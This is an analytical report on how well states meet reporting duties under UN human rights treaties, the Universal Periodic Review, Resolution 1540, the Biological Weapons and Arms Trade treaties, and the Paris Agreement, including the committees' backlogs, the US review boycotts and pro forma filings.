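Roughly 1,300 treaty memberships require repeated reports, and the interval between reports determines how many are due each year. The table compares that number with the 136 reports a year that the committees examined in 2022 and 2023.

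| Interval between reports | Reports due per year | Reports added to the backlog per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 325 | 189 |
| 5 years | 260 | 124 |
| 8 years | 163 | 27 |

The treaties mostly require reports every four or five years, so if every state complied, the committees would receive about twice as many reports as they could review. The committees' chairs have asked for a fixed eight-year cycle. Even on that cycle, the number of reports would have slightly exceeded the committees' capacity in 2023, before the recent cuts.

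If all 483 overdue reports had arrived on 1 January 2024, the backlog would have reached 856, and the committees would have needed more than six years to clear it, again assuming no new reports. The backlog is as small as it is partly because so many governments do not file.

The number of reports the committees can review depends partly on their meeting time. The UN planned 57 weeks of meetings a year for state reports across all committees, with about 2.4 reports examined per week. At that rate, 260 reports would take around 109 weeks of meetings.

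The General Assembly adjusts the committees' meeting time using a formula based on how many reports states have filed. The formula takes the yearly average over the previous four years and adds 5% to reduce the backlog. With an average of 116, it provides time for about 121 reports, fewer than the committees were already examining. If filings then jumped to 260 in a single year, the four-year average would rise to 152 and the committees would get time for 159, leaving 101 of that year's reports unexamined. States' late filing therefore keeps the committees' meeting time short, and a sudden improvement would overwhelm them for several years.

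Even this formula has not guaranteed staff. The Assembly approved more meeting time for 2021 without the staff to support it. It approved extra posts for 2024, but because of a hiring freeze the UN had filled none of them when the Secretary-General finished his report. The same staff also draft decisions on complaints from individuals, 1,913 of which were waiting at the end of 2023. The committees could not use all the meeting time they already had for complaints, so more time alone would not have solved the problem.

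### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The hiring freeze began in July 2023, when the UN was running short of cash. In 2024 the children's rights and women's rights committees each lost a meeting at which they would have prepared questions for governments. In 2025 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the civil and political rights covenant, lost its whole autumn session.

The UN cancelled about 40% of the committees' scheduled meeting time in 2026. According to ISHR, this postponed 51 state reviews and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints. Those 51 reviews are close to 40% of the 136 in a normal year, and losing them would leave about 85. Under the eight-year cycle that the committees' chairs want, 163 reports would arrive each year. The backlog would then grow by about 27 reports a year at the normal rate of review, and by about 78 if every year were like 2026.

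The cuts affected the committees differently:

- The Human Rights Committee lost an entire session for the second year running.
- The committee on economic, social and cultural rights had one session cut from four weeks to two and a half.
- The women's rights committee lost more than a third of its meeting time. It questioned only eight states and had 31 reports waiting, almost four years' work at that pace.
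- The children's rights committee lost one of its three sessions, and its reviews fell to 15, from 24 in 2024.

ISHR also reports that the gap between a state's reviews could reach 14 years, which is plausible given how few states the committees review. The children's rights convention has 196 parties, so its committee would need about 8 years to review them all at 24 a year, and about 13 years at 15 a year. The Human Rights Committee examined five states (Andorra, Canada, Chad, Moldova and Slovakia) at its session in March 2026, and its covenant has 175 parties, according to UN Geneva (2026). With two sessions of that size a year, it would need more than 17 years to review them all.

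The committees have reduced the effects by working online between sessions and meeting outside groups virtually, as TB-Net, a network of organisations that work with the committees, acknowledges in *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). Governments have offered little extra help. In November 2026 the General Assembly's human rights committee was preparing to adopt a resolution that, according to ISHR, repeated commitments from two years earlier and added no new measures.

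### A deadline without a reader

The review backlog weakens the already small incentive to file on time. A government that files on time in 2026 may wait four years for its review. By then its statistics will be old, and the committee will probably ask for an update, so officials will have to do some of the work twice. A government that files two years late avoids some of that repeated work and may also delay its review, which is an advantage if it expects harsh criticism.

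Delayed reviews also make more work for campaign groups, which write their own reports for the committees. IWRAW Asia Pacific points out that these groups then have to cover more than the usual four years of laws and policies. A gap of 14 years would also span several elections in most democracies, so the ministers who received one set of recommendations would rarely be in office to answer for them at the next review.

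A deadline can still be useful when the committee is slow to review reports. Ministries have to collect information to write a report, and journalists and opposition politicians can use the report once it is public. But these benefits depend on a government being fairly honest about its own failings. The committee is there to question governments that aren't, and it can't if it never gets to their reports. Governments also know how long the queue is, so a reminder about a late report has less effect when the previous one is still waiting for review.

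### One review for every state

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which governments review one another's human rights records at the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, has mostly avoided these problems. According to UPR Info (2026), a group that follows the process, the UPR covers every UN member regardless of which treaties that state has ratified. Each state therefore has one scheduled review per cycle instead of separate deadlines under several treaties.

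The workload also fits the timetable. The Council reviews about 14 states at each session and holds three sessions a year, so it can review all 193 UN member states in about four and a half years. Raja (2025), in *UN*, gives the same length for the cycle. Diplomats from other governments ask the questions, so the Council does not need a small committee of experts to read every report in depth.

Attendance was almost perfect for most of two decades. The first three cycles included nearly 580 reviews, and every state eventually took part, even North Korea. Israel stayed away in 2013 because it thought the Council was biased against it, but it returned nine months later after the UN rescheduled its review, according to NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026).

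This attendance record is striking because the UPR has a weaker legal basis than treaty reporting. It rests on resolutions of the General Assembly and the Council, whereas states owe treaty reports under agreements they chose to join. Attending is easier than writing eight reports, and attendance doesn't show how candid a delegation was. But absence is also much more visible. A government that misses its scheduled review is embarrassed in front of its peers, while an overdue treaty report is one entry in a long list. In March 2000 the United States had five overdue reports under the three treaties it had joined, which was hardly unusual because 187 of 193 states were behind.

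### The United States stays away

The United States announced in August 2025 that it would boycott its Universal Periodic Review that November. It had already left the Human Rights Council, which it accused of bias against the United States and Israel. Leaving did not exempt it, because the review covers all UN members.

The United States sent no national report. A compilation of UN findings and a summary of submissions from outside groups were ready for the review, but the US delegation did not appear by the Council's deadline on the afternoon of 7 November 2025.

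The Council responded the same day. It expressed regret and called on the United States to resume cooperation, in a decision that Raja describes. It also asked its president to press the matter and report back, and it moved the review to the November 2026 session but allowed for an earlier date. Members adopted the decision without a vote at a meeting that lasted under ten minutes, according to the UN Web TV recording *Organizational meeting on a decision on non-cooperation of a State under review*.

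The United States missed its review again on 10 November 2026, making it the only country ever to do so twice. The State Department told reporters that "we give no credibility to the agency". It also argued that taking part would imply support for the Council, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026). AP's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026) reports that the Council, again without a vote, postponed the review until January 2027, citing "continued non-cooperation".

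The Council holds that a review cannot go ahead without the state concerned, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human* (2026). Rights groups want it to hold one anyway. Governments had already drawn up questions for the American delegation, including some on the death penalty and abortion, and campaigners had travelled to Geneva with evidence. UN insiders told NPR they feared that if a review could go ahead without the state, other governments might also stay away, leaving campaigners to present their evidence with no government delegation present from the country under review.

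The Council's caution made more sense in 2025, when it could hope that the United States would return as Israel had. After a second absence, another two months seem less likely to change anything, because Washington objects to the Council itself and not to the date. Repeated postponement also shows other governments that they can delay a review by refusing to attend. Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, warned that the review system's credibility was at risk if the leading power neither attended nor justified its absence.

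Campaigners have suggested other responses. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies asked the UN human rights chief to present an update on the United States in early 2027. ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) calls for the Council to scrutinize the country more closely. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) urges UN members to ensure there are consequences. The Council has few sanctions available and has not used any so far.

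One other state has partly withdrawn from the current cycle. Nicaragua presented its national report and heard other governments' recommendations, but then stopped cooperating and missed the meeting at which the Council was to adopt the outcome. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026). There is no sign yet of a wider boycott. But the Council must soon decide when the next cycle will begin, and by then it may still have two reviews from this one to finish.

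## Resolution 1540 and other arms control reports: first filings and fading updates

Almost every government has filed a first report under Resolution 1540, but very few now send updates. By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members (96%) had reported at least once, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). In the sixteen months before that briefing, only two states sent additional information. By comparison, the human rights committees receive over a hundred reports a year, despite late filing.

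### What a 1540 report covers

A 1540 report is mainly meant to tell the 1540 Committee what a government has done, or intends to do, under the resolution's three binding paragraphs. A full report would explain which laws ban private groups from making or trading nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, how the state accounts for and guards dangerous materials, how it polices its borders, and how it controls exports, including their transport and financing. States can also cover other matters, such as their lists of controlled goods and their work with industry.

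Because reports can include planned steps, a government without an export control law can truthfully say that it plans to pass one. The committee would learn whether it did only from a later report.

The Security Council has never set a date for reports after the first. In a follow-up resolution of April 2006, included in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' collection *1540 Committee* (2008), the Council called on states that had not yet reported to do so "without delay". It only encouraged the others to provide more information "at any time" or when the committee asked for it. The committee's current guidelines are loose about both timing and format, so each government decides when to send more information unless the committee asks.

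### First reports since 2004

Only about 50 states filed by the original deadline of 28 October 2004, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The UN then had 191 members, so about 26% filed on time, compared with 9% for the 2025 climate pledges and 60% for the first climate transparency reports.

| Date | States that had filed a first report | States that had not |
|---|---|---|
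| 28 October 2004 (date requested) | about 50 | about 141 |
| 1 June 2005 | about 120 | about 71 |
| 16 December 2005 | 124 | 67 |
| 20 April 2006 | 129 | 62 |
| 2016 review | 176 | 17 |
| 31 March 2019 | 182 | 11 |
| March 2022 | 185 | 8 |
| March 2026 | 185 | 8 |

Most of the late reports came quickly. The median state, the 96th of 191 to file, reported before June 2005. The median delay was therefore at most about seven months, even counting the states that had not filed.

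Filing then almost stopped. About 70 states reported in the seven months after the deadline, but only about four reported in the next six and a half months. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2005) kept sending reminders that year and also appealed to Latin American, Caribbean and Asian governments at two meetings in New York. The reminders may have helped bring in the early reports, but they had little effect on the 67 states that had still not reported in December.

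Those states took years to file. Another 47 filed between April 2006 and the 2016 review, six more by March 2019 and three by March 2022. The last was Mozambique, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2022). The total was still 185 four years later, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

### The eight that have never filed

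The committee's chairs have regularly told the Council how many states have not reported, without naming them. The names here come from African newspapers. The Standard's *UN calls on Gambia to submit national report on Resolution 1540* lists Chad, Eswatini, The Gambia, Guinea, Mali, Mauritania, North Korea and Somalia, and Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report on Preventing Terrorist Access* lists the same eight.

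The newspapers' list fits the committee's own figures. According to the 1540 Committee's *Quarterly Message from the Chair* (2019), eleven states had not filed as of March 2019, nine in Africa and two in Asia. The Central African Republic filed that August and Mozambique followed, which leaves seven African states, the same number the newspapers name in addition to North Korea.

Six of the eight are on the UN's list of least developed countries, all but Eswatini and North Korea. The missing African reports are more than a formality, because the resolution exists to keep weapons from armed groups like those that Chad, Mali and Somalia have fought for years. None of the seven African states has a nuclear weapons programme, but a state with weak border controls may matter to the committee even if it produces nothing dangerous itself. North Korea, by contrast, has nuclear weapons, is under Council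 sanctions because of them, and could presumably write a report if it wanted to.

Somalia joined the Security Council for 2025 and 2026. Every Council member also sits on the 1540 Committee, so Somalia belongs to the committee that is waiting for its report. At the Council's meeting in August 2025, Somalia's representative praised the committee's outreach and training, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*.

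The committee has tried letters and practical help. In March 2019 the chair wrote to all eleven states that had not filed and asked them to do so by June. Eswatini and The Gambia sent officials to a training course in Addis Ababa the same month. Two of the committee's experts had travelled to Mali in October 2018 to help draft its first report, as the chair told the UN Security Council in 2019. None of these three states has filed. The committee wrote to the remaining eight in June 2024, held meetings with several of them, and wrote again in September 2025. The journalist Fatou Krubally reported that when The Gambia's foreign minister was questioned in parliament about the delay, the minister could not give a date for filing.

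So the last few states differ from those that were merely slow. When one of the first 120 missed the deadline, its report was usually months late, whereas the last eight reports are more than twenty years late. The committee has already tried nearly everything it can to obtain them.

### Additional reports and what prompted them

By August 2025, states had sent the committee 539 reports. Of these, 185 were first reports and 354 were additional ones, fewer than two per reporting state in almost 21 years.

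That averages about 17 a year. Two arrived between late March 2024 and early August 2025, or about one and a half a year, which is less than a tenth of the long-run average. At the recent pace, the 185 states would need more than a century to update their reports once each.

The 1540 Committee prompted some of the earlier additional reports. In 2005 it studied the first reports and then wrote to governments' missions in New York for clarification or further information, as its chair told the Security Council in a briefing that year. An additional report from this period could therefore answer a question about the first one without describing any new developments.

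In March 2019 the committee made a broader request, asking every state that had reported to send up-to-date information by August. It was preparing a comprehensive review, its periodic study of how far states have carried out the resolution. Cuba sent an additional report that same month.

States reported far less in 2025. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* (2025), a running list of additions to its website, includes one additional national report that year, from Laos. The report and its cover note, *Note verbale dated 3 June 2025* (2025) from the Permanent Mission of the Lao People's Democratic Republic, total six pages. Nigeria held a workshop in April to validate its own update, but the committee had not posted a Nigerian report by the end of December.

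Governments may update their reports only when the committee asks all of them at once. The timing fits, since 2024 and early 2025 fell between reviews. But the committee also had no chair for the first five months of 2025, and its members could not agree on a work programme for the year. Governments may have seen little point in updating a body that was barely meeting.

The committee can still get an answer from dozens of governments, however, if the task is small enough. During 2024 it pressed states to name an official as their contact point for the resolution or to confirm the existing one, and 42 did so. Another 20 updated their contact details in 2025. A foreign ministry can replace a name with one letter, while a proper update to a national report needs information from customs, health, defence and justice officials.

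### Old reports and the up-to-date rate

An ever-filed rate of 96% counts a state that reported once, in October 2004, the same as one that has sent several updates since. The measure has this weakness everywhere, but it is a bigger problem here than under the climate or human rights treaties because the up-to-date rate does not work here either.

The resolutions set a deadline only for a state's first report under Resolution 1540, so a state that filed one in 2004 has nothing overdue. The share of states that are strictly up to date is therefore also 96%, however old their reports are. The equivalent share for the human rights treaties was 27% at the end of 2023. Yet a reader looking for recent information from governments will find far more of it in the human rights reports, because those treaties keep setting new deadlines.

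Updates have no deadline, so none counts as late. If each state had owed one every five years after its first report, as parties to the Paris Agreement do with their pledges, about 600 updates would have fallen due by August 2025, by a rough calculation. States sent 354. The number that would have met such a schedule must be lower still, because the 354 include clarifications sent soon after a first report and, in some cases, several updates from the same state.

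A criminal law that a government described in 2004 may still be in force, and the committee's experts can look up newer laws without the government's help. But a promise to draft legislation needs a follow-up, and an account of how customs officers inspect cargo may no longer be accurate after a war or a change of government. Even a fairly recent first report can be the only one. The Central African Republic's dates from August 2019, and the table on the country that the 1540 Committee (2020) approved sixteen months later listed no additional reports.

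Technology has also changed since 2004, so a report filed then is unlikely to address the questions that have arisen since. Algeria's delegate told the Council in August 2025 that technical advances, including artificial intelligence, had intensified the threat. South Korea's delegate asked whether the committee's template for recording national measures, last revised in 2017, still covered the subject properly.

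### What the 2027 review will have to work with

The committee must finish its next comprehensive review before December 2027. A first report filed on time would by then be 23 years old.

The 1540 Committee planned to start refreshing its information on each state in 2026, according to its *Open Briefing for Member States and International, Regional and Subregional Organizations* (2025). UNODA's newsletter, the *1540er* (2026), reports that the committee then invited governments to send updates by the end of May 2026. This invitation is the closest thing to a deadline that most of the 185 states have had since the 2019 request. It is also a better test of the updating system than the quiet years before it, because every state has received the same request for the same purpose.

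If a government does not reply, the experts will have to rely on its earlier reports and public sources. They also have 48 voluntary action plans, which can be useful because they list what a government intends to do next. But these plans come from only 39 states, a fifth of UN members, and they need follow-up just as the reports do.

The group of experts is also short-handed: it should have nine members, but in March 2026 it had six. If they divided the UN's members evenly, each would have about 32 states to check instead of 21. The experts also need the committee's approval for their proposals, and any member can object. The United States accuses Russia of using this rule to keep experts away from training events and conferences. Russia replies that the committee must stick to its mandate and should not become an inspectorate. An expert who cannot attend a regional meeting loses a chance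 to ask officials why their country's information is out of date.

Updates collected early can be out of date by the time the review ends. For the previous review, the committee wanted them by August 2019, but the pandemic slowed its work, and the Council extended its mandate to November 2022 so that it could finish. By then, updates sent on time were more than three years old. If the 2027 review keeps to its schedule, updates from May 2026 will be at most about a year and a half old when it ends.

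### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate to check compliance with its ban. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year instead, and they expanded the forms in 1991. The topics of these confidence-building returns include high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws and vaccine factories. Returns are due by 15 April and describe the previous calendar year. The commitment to file is political, so a missing return does not breach the treaty itself.

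Only a small minority of parties filed in the late 1980s, and fewer than half filed in any year before 2020. The share passed one half in the early 2020s and has since been between 50% and 60%, which is roughly a hundred of the nearly 190 parties each year.

The biological weapons returns show no sign of the decline after the first filing that appears in the 1540 record. The comparison needs some care, because 1540 reporting began with a burst after a new and widely publicised Council decision, while the biological weapons returns began with little attention and gained filers slowly, so they had no early peak to fall from. The returns are also easier to repeat, because a state can tick a box on the form to declare that nothing has changed.

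The 1540 Committee has a report from nearly every country, but many could be twenty years old. Only a little over half of the parties submit biological weapons returns in a given year, but a return filed on time describes the year that has just ended. If a country has filed a recent return, it is probably a better source than the country's 1540 report on which high-security laboratories it operates today.

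A yearly deadline gives governments another occasion to file each spring, even if they missed the last one, but it does not by itself secure good participation. For decades, fewer than half the parties have filed returns.

### Reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, regulates international sales of conventional weapons. It imposes three legally binding reporting duties. Each party must submit an initial report on its laws and controls within a year of the treaty taking effect for it, and an annual report on its arms exports and imports by 31 May. Parties must also report any new measures "when appropriate", a phrase close to the one in the 1540 guidelines.

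By 2023, 22 Arms Trade Treaty parties had not filed an initial report that was due, about a fifth of those required to file. Twelve were in Africa and ten were small island states, so many had poor or small administrations, as do many of the eight states that have not reported under Resolution 1540. Treaty parties have done worse on first reports than UN members have under the resolution, although they joined voluntarily and have a firm legal duty to file. They have also had less time. In 2013, when the resolution was about as old as the treaty was in 2023, the 1540 Committee was still waiting for first reports from about twenty states.

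Annual reporting has declined. Well over four fifths of the 61 parties that owed a report for 2015 eventually filed one, but the share for the early 2020s was closer to three fifths. Part of the gap will close, since some parties file months or even years late, but the decline has lasted too long for lateness alone to explain it.

It would be wrong to conclude that most of the early filers lost interest. The number of annual reports actually rose, from a little over 50 for 2015 to somewhere between 60 and 70 in the early 2020s. Over the same period the number of parties under the duty grew from 61 to more than 110. Much of the fall in the rate could therefore come from newer parties that never established a habit of reporting, while the early ones mostly carried on. (The public also sees fewer reports than these totals suggest, because some governments file confidentially.)

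The closest parallel with Resolution 1540 is the third duty, to update the initial report. Only a handful of the treaty's more than one hundred parties had done so by the early 2020s, although many must have changed a law, a control list or a licensing procedure in the meantime. In the same years, sixty or more governments filed the treaty's annual report, which has a due date. The two documents differ in difficulty, and a government whose rules have not changed owes no update. Even so, the number of updates is very low, and because they have no due date, it is hard to see how the treaty's secretariat could show that any particular state was late.

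## What the documents contain: evidence of pro forma filing

A one-page letter and a 300-page report count equally toward a filing rate, so the only way to find out how many submissions are pro forma is to read them.

### How to spot a pro forma document

The simplest check is to compare a report with the previous one and mark the sentences that have not changed. Heavy repetition suggests that an official changed the date and resubmitted the old text, although a description of a law still in force ought to stay the same. Checking for missing fields is easy under the Paris rules but impossible under Resolution 1540, which has no required fields.

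It takes more knowledge to notice that a government has listed its laws without any data on their use. A report on export controls might name the statute but leave out how many licences officials refused or how many smugglers were prosecuted. A nil return, in which a government declares that it has nothing to report, is harder still to judge because it may be true. Readers can sometimes check it against other countries' returns, since an arms import that one government leaves out may be listed as an export in another's return.

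Experts who review BTRs have disagreed about how to treat a government that describes its progress in words but leaves out the required table. The experts who head the review teams settled this in UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). A team should recommend that the government provide the table whenever the rules require it, unless the government has put it in the report itself instead of using the UN's reporting software. The lead reviewers also needed common guidance on seven other points.

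Researchers who code documents usually have two people read the same sample and then compare results. Raw agreement flatters them when most documents are fine. Suppose two coders read 100 reports. Both mark the same 10 as pro forma and the same 75 as substantive. Of the other 15, one coder flags 8 and the other flags 7. They agree on 85% of the reports, but two people using the label this often would agree on about 71% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

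(0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

That level of agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. The two readers' totals would look close, at 18 and 17 pro forma reports, even though they agreed on only 10 of the 25 reports that either of them flagged. So a published share of pro forma reports can be fairly stable even when the specific reports flagged depend on who read them.

Coders also have to be clear about what they are counting. Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries' First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026), a coded reading of 23 BTRs, reports that 64% included gender mainstreaming. No whole number of reports out of 23 gives 64%, so the figure must have a different base or contain an error. Checking only whether a topic is present is also a weak test, since a government might pass it with a single paragraph.

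### Restated and weakened pledges in the 2020 round

Analysts usually compare a new climate pledge with the old one by calculating how many tonnes each would let the country emit in the target year, because a percentage target can stay the same while its baseline changes.

The UN Environment Programme compared the pledges that governments had filed by the end of September 2021 with their previous ones. About half of the new pledges implied lower emissions in 2030, nearly a fifth did not, and about a third gave too little detail to compare. The countries whose pledges did not imply lower emissions produced about 13% of the world's total, against 7% for those whose pledges could not be compared. So the vaguest pledges came mostly from small emitters, while some large emitters filed clear pledges that promised no more than before.

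| Party and date of filing | Earlier target for 2030 | Target in the new filing | Change in permitted 2030 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, March 2020 | 26% below 2013 | the same | none |
| New Zealand, April 2020 | 30% below 2005 | the same | none |
| Australia, December 2020 | 26–28% below 2005 | the same | none |
| Brazil, December 2020 | 43% below 2005 | the same percentage, higher baseline | up by about 400 million tonnes |
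| Mexico, December 2020 | 22% below projected emissions | the same percentage, higher projection | up by about 14 million tonnes |

Brazil had raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion, so a 43% cut from the 2005 level would leave 1.6 billion tonnes instead of 1.2 billion. Mexico raised its projection of its 2030 emissions from 973 million tonnes to 991 million. Greenpeace challenged Mexico's pledge in court, and judges suspended it in 2021.

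Only the first three cases come close to pro forma filing, because anyone who knew the old target learned little from the new one. Brazil and Mexico weakened their pledges, which is arguably worse, but their documents did give readers new information. An analyst who groups all five as "no increase in ambition" is assessing climate policy rather than reporting.

All five countries replaced these targets with stronger ones within three years, although Brazil's new target roughly returned to its original level. Critics may have contributed, but Australia and Brazil had also changed governments first, which is probably the bigger reason in those two cases.

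### More detail in 2025, but no faster cuts

The pledges of the 2025 round contain more information. CGTN (2025) reported that the UN climate secretariat's synthesis of the first 64 showed better quality and wider economic coverage. The UN Development Programme's *A Decade of the Paris Agreement* (2026) covers the 128 pledges that parties had filed by the end of 2025. Of these, 89% expanded the policies for cutting emissions in particular sectors, 38% added new gases and 31% added a new sector or part of one. Over three quarters set an economy-wide target for 2035.

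UNDP has a stake in how these pledges are judged, because the UN helped 61 of these countries prepare them under a programme that UNDP runs. It found that around 80% of the pledges mention plans to reduce the share of fossil fuels in the energy mix, but only 63% include a numerical renewable energy target. Mentioning a plan is much easier than writing a numerical target, and it gives later readers no number to check progress against.

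The new pledges are more detailed than earlier ones, but they do not imply faster emissions cuts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that they imply energy-related carbon dioxide emissions will grow by 0.4% a year from 2024 to 2035, or fall by 0.3% a year if countries also meet the targets that depend on conditions such as foreign finance. The pledges from the Glasgow round implied a fall of about 1% a year to 2030.

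That comparison overstates how much the remaining parties' pledges have weakened. The IEA's totals reflect the American withdrawal from the agreement, so part of the slowdown comes from a missing pledge rather than weaker ones. Advanced economies' new pledges imply cuts of 5.5% a year, while those of developing economies imply growth of 2.6% a year, almost the same as the 2.7% in the previous round.

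By June 2025, early in the round, 11 of the 40 countries that the Climate Action Tracker assesses had filed, and none of the 40 had strengthened its 2030 target, according to NewClimate Institute (2025), one of the tracker's partners. UNDP looked at many more countries six months later and found "several" with stronger 2030 targets, so the two findings are consistent.

A pledge can repeat an old target and still make new commitments, so checking the target alone can mislead. Barbados kept its 2030 target of 70% below projected emissions, but it added a target for 2035 and promised to pay for 65% of the cost itself, up from 50%. Nigeria made a less noticeable change that may matter more. It replaced a target measured against projected emissions with a cut of 32.2% from 2018 levels by 2035, so it can no longer loosen its pledge by raising a forecast, as Mexico did.

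### When does a copy count as a new pledge?

The Paris compliance committee has not agreed on what makes an NDC "successive", and its three rival readings would lead it to treat copies of earlier NDCs very differently. For example, a hypothetical country's current pledge might be a 40% cut by 2030.

A government that files the same pledge again with a new cover would not satisfy members who require a later end date, or those who require the new pledge to go beyond the old one in some other way. Members who refer to the five-year cycle and the global stocktake might accept it if the government could explain how the stocktake had informed its decision to change nothing.

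Now suppose the country promises the same 40% cut by 2035 instead. This satisfies the members who want a later end date, although it gives the country five more years to do what it had already promised. The same members would reject a tougher target for 2030 with nothing for 2035. They have a practical reason, because a pledge that stops in 2030 leaves nothing in force afterwards. But the parties only encouraged a 2035 end date, so it's hard to treat that date as a legal requirement.

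In practice the committee checks a pledge's date, and it has published no finding that a party's pledge was too similar to its previous one. The International Court of Justice's opinion is that filing as a formality is not enough. That supports a stricter test, but the committee would need to agree on one first.

In 2025, some governments sent the secretariat documents for the NDC registry without describing them as NDCs or updates. The committee told the secretariat to ask the governments what they had meant to submit, according to UNFCCC. That is sensible, but it leaves each government to decide whether its own document counts.

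### Who reads the transparency reports

BTRs get a much closer reading than NDCs. C2ES (2025) describes two levels of review, an independent assessment by technical experts followed by a peer discussion among governments. Governments nominate the experts to a UN roster, and the secretariat picks a team for each report. UN Climate Change's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025) reports that the secretariat held 29 reviews with 225 experts in the first half of 2025, or nearly eight experts per review. The team travelled to the country in 25 of them.

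Ghana filed its report on 28 December 2024, three days before the deadline. A year later, one such team, made up of eight experts from eight countries, including Germany, Sudan and Zimbabwe, spent a week reviewing it in Bonn. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026) lists gaps the team found in the emissions inventory for every sector: energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. For agriculture and waste, the team also concluded that Ghana had not explained its methods and data clearly enough.

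Ghana's report was not pro forma. It provided emissions data for every year from 1990 to 2022 and figures for tracking 34 policies. Ghana reported that those policies had reduced its 2022 emissions by 28.7 million tonnes compared with what it would otherwise have emitted, 45% of its goal for 2030. The experts could fault the details because the report contained so many. The number of recommendations reviewers make is therefore a poor measure of whether a report is empty, and a government might receive fewer of them by reporting less.

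Other early reviews seem to have been similar. Transparency Partnership's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a set of training slides for officials, describes many small inconsistencies, some of which a government cannot fix because it lacks the data. It advises putting these in an improvement plan and treating the review as help with the next report.

That help often comes late. The UN published Ghana's review on 4 September 2026, twenty months after the government filed and less than four months before its second report was due. Ghana took only six weeks to comment on the draft, so most of the delay had other causes. By 10 July 2026, the experts had reviewed 84 of the roughly 133 first BTRs, and the compliance committee had 43 final reviews to work with, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). The Commonwealth Secretariat blames funding gaps and a shortage of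 trained reviewers.

The experts also check only whether a report follows the reporting rules, not whether the country's target is ambitious. The government, not the experts, assesses whether it has received the foreign support on which it made a target conditional, and the lead reviewers noted that many parties never say what the conditions are. This matters for Ghana because 39.4 million of the 64 million tonnes in its 2030 goal are conditional.

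### Why no report is yet "significantly and persistently" inconsistent

The compliance committee has never used its power to take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a BTR, partly because it does not yet know what the phrase means.

UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) describes an initial trial in which the secretariat randomly divided the first 24 final reviews among the committee's members and alternates. There were also 24 members and alternates, so each probably read about one review. That would have familiarized them with the material but shown little about whether two members would judge the same report alike.

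In March 2026, the committee acknowledged that an inconsistency must be both significant and persistent, according to slides its co-chairs presented to the lead reviewers that May. In *Interaction with the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC)*, AlJubran and Voigt (2026) cite wrong or incomplete information on financial or other support, with no explanation, as one example of a significant inconsistency. They suggest that a party must have left an inconsistency unaddressed "at least 2 or 3 times" for it to count as persistent.

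Under that suggestion, the power would go unused for years. There has been only one round of BTRs, so no fault can yet have persisted from one report to the next. The second reports are due at the end of 2026, and if they take as long to review as Ghana's first, the final reviews will arrive in the second half of 2028. A test that required three faulty reports could not be met until about 2030.

A committee could treat a blank first report as serious without waiting for a second. The argument for waiting is that many governments are reporting under these rules for the first time and deserve a chance to improve. That is fair for a country with gaps in its waste data, but less convincing for a rich country that leaves out its climate finance. A significance test could separate the two cases. In July the committee discussed possible criteria again and left volunteers to work on them before its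 September meeting.

### Blank cells in the 1540 tables

The 1540 Committee has no formal review like this, but its experts use the national reports to fill in a table for each country, called a matrix, with hundreds of cells. The rows list measures such as a ban on making weapons, a system of accounting for dangerous materials, or export controls. Separate columns cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the experts record both the law and the penalties for breaking it.

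The experts start with what the government has reported, then add other official material, such as published legislation and information the state has given other international bodies. The committee approves the result. A filled cell means only that the experts found a relevant measure, which may not fully meet the state's obligation. The committee says the tables are not a tool for measuring compliance.

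A blank cell may mean that the country has no such law, or that it has one that it never reported and the experts never found, perhaps because nobody has translated it. Blanks tend to be more common for biological materials than for nuclear or chemical ones. This may partly reflect weaker laws, but international inspectorates also collect information on nuclear and chemical controls, and no equivalent body does so for biological ones.

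The experts add so much themselves that a well-filled table doesn't prove the state's report was good. A state that sent a one-paragraph letter but had a good online database of its laws could end up with most of its cells filled. To find out how much the letter contributed, a reader would have to compare it with the cells. The tables also record laws better than they record enforcement. A state that banned biological weapons trafficking in 2004 but has never inspected a laboratory since can still have a filled cell for the ban.

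### Nil, unchanged and confidential returns

A government filling in the Biological Weapons Convention's forms can tick a box for no change or declare that it has nothing to report. A small state with no high-security laboratory can truthfully declare nothing to report every spring. The yearly totals of returns count such a declaration the same as a full set of forms, so a filing rate of 50–60% overstates how many states provide new detail. But not all of these returns are pro forma, because "nothing has changed" is useful information if it's true.

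Under the Arms Trade Treaty, confidentiality is the bigger problem. Only one or two of the fifty-odd annual reports for 2015 were confidential, but by the early 2020s roughly a third were. Other parties can still read these reports, but journalists and researchers can't, and they are the people most likely to notice an empty report. Public access is also limited under the Biological Weapons Convention, where only a minority of returns are public.

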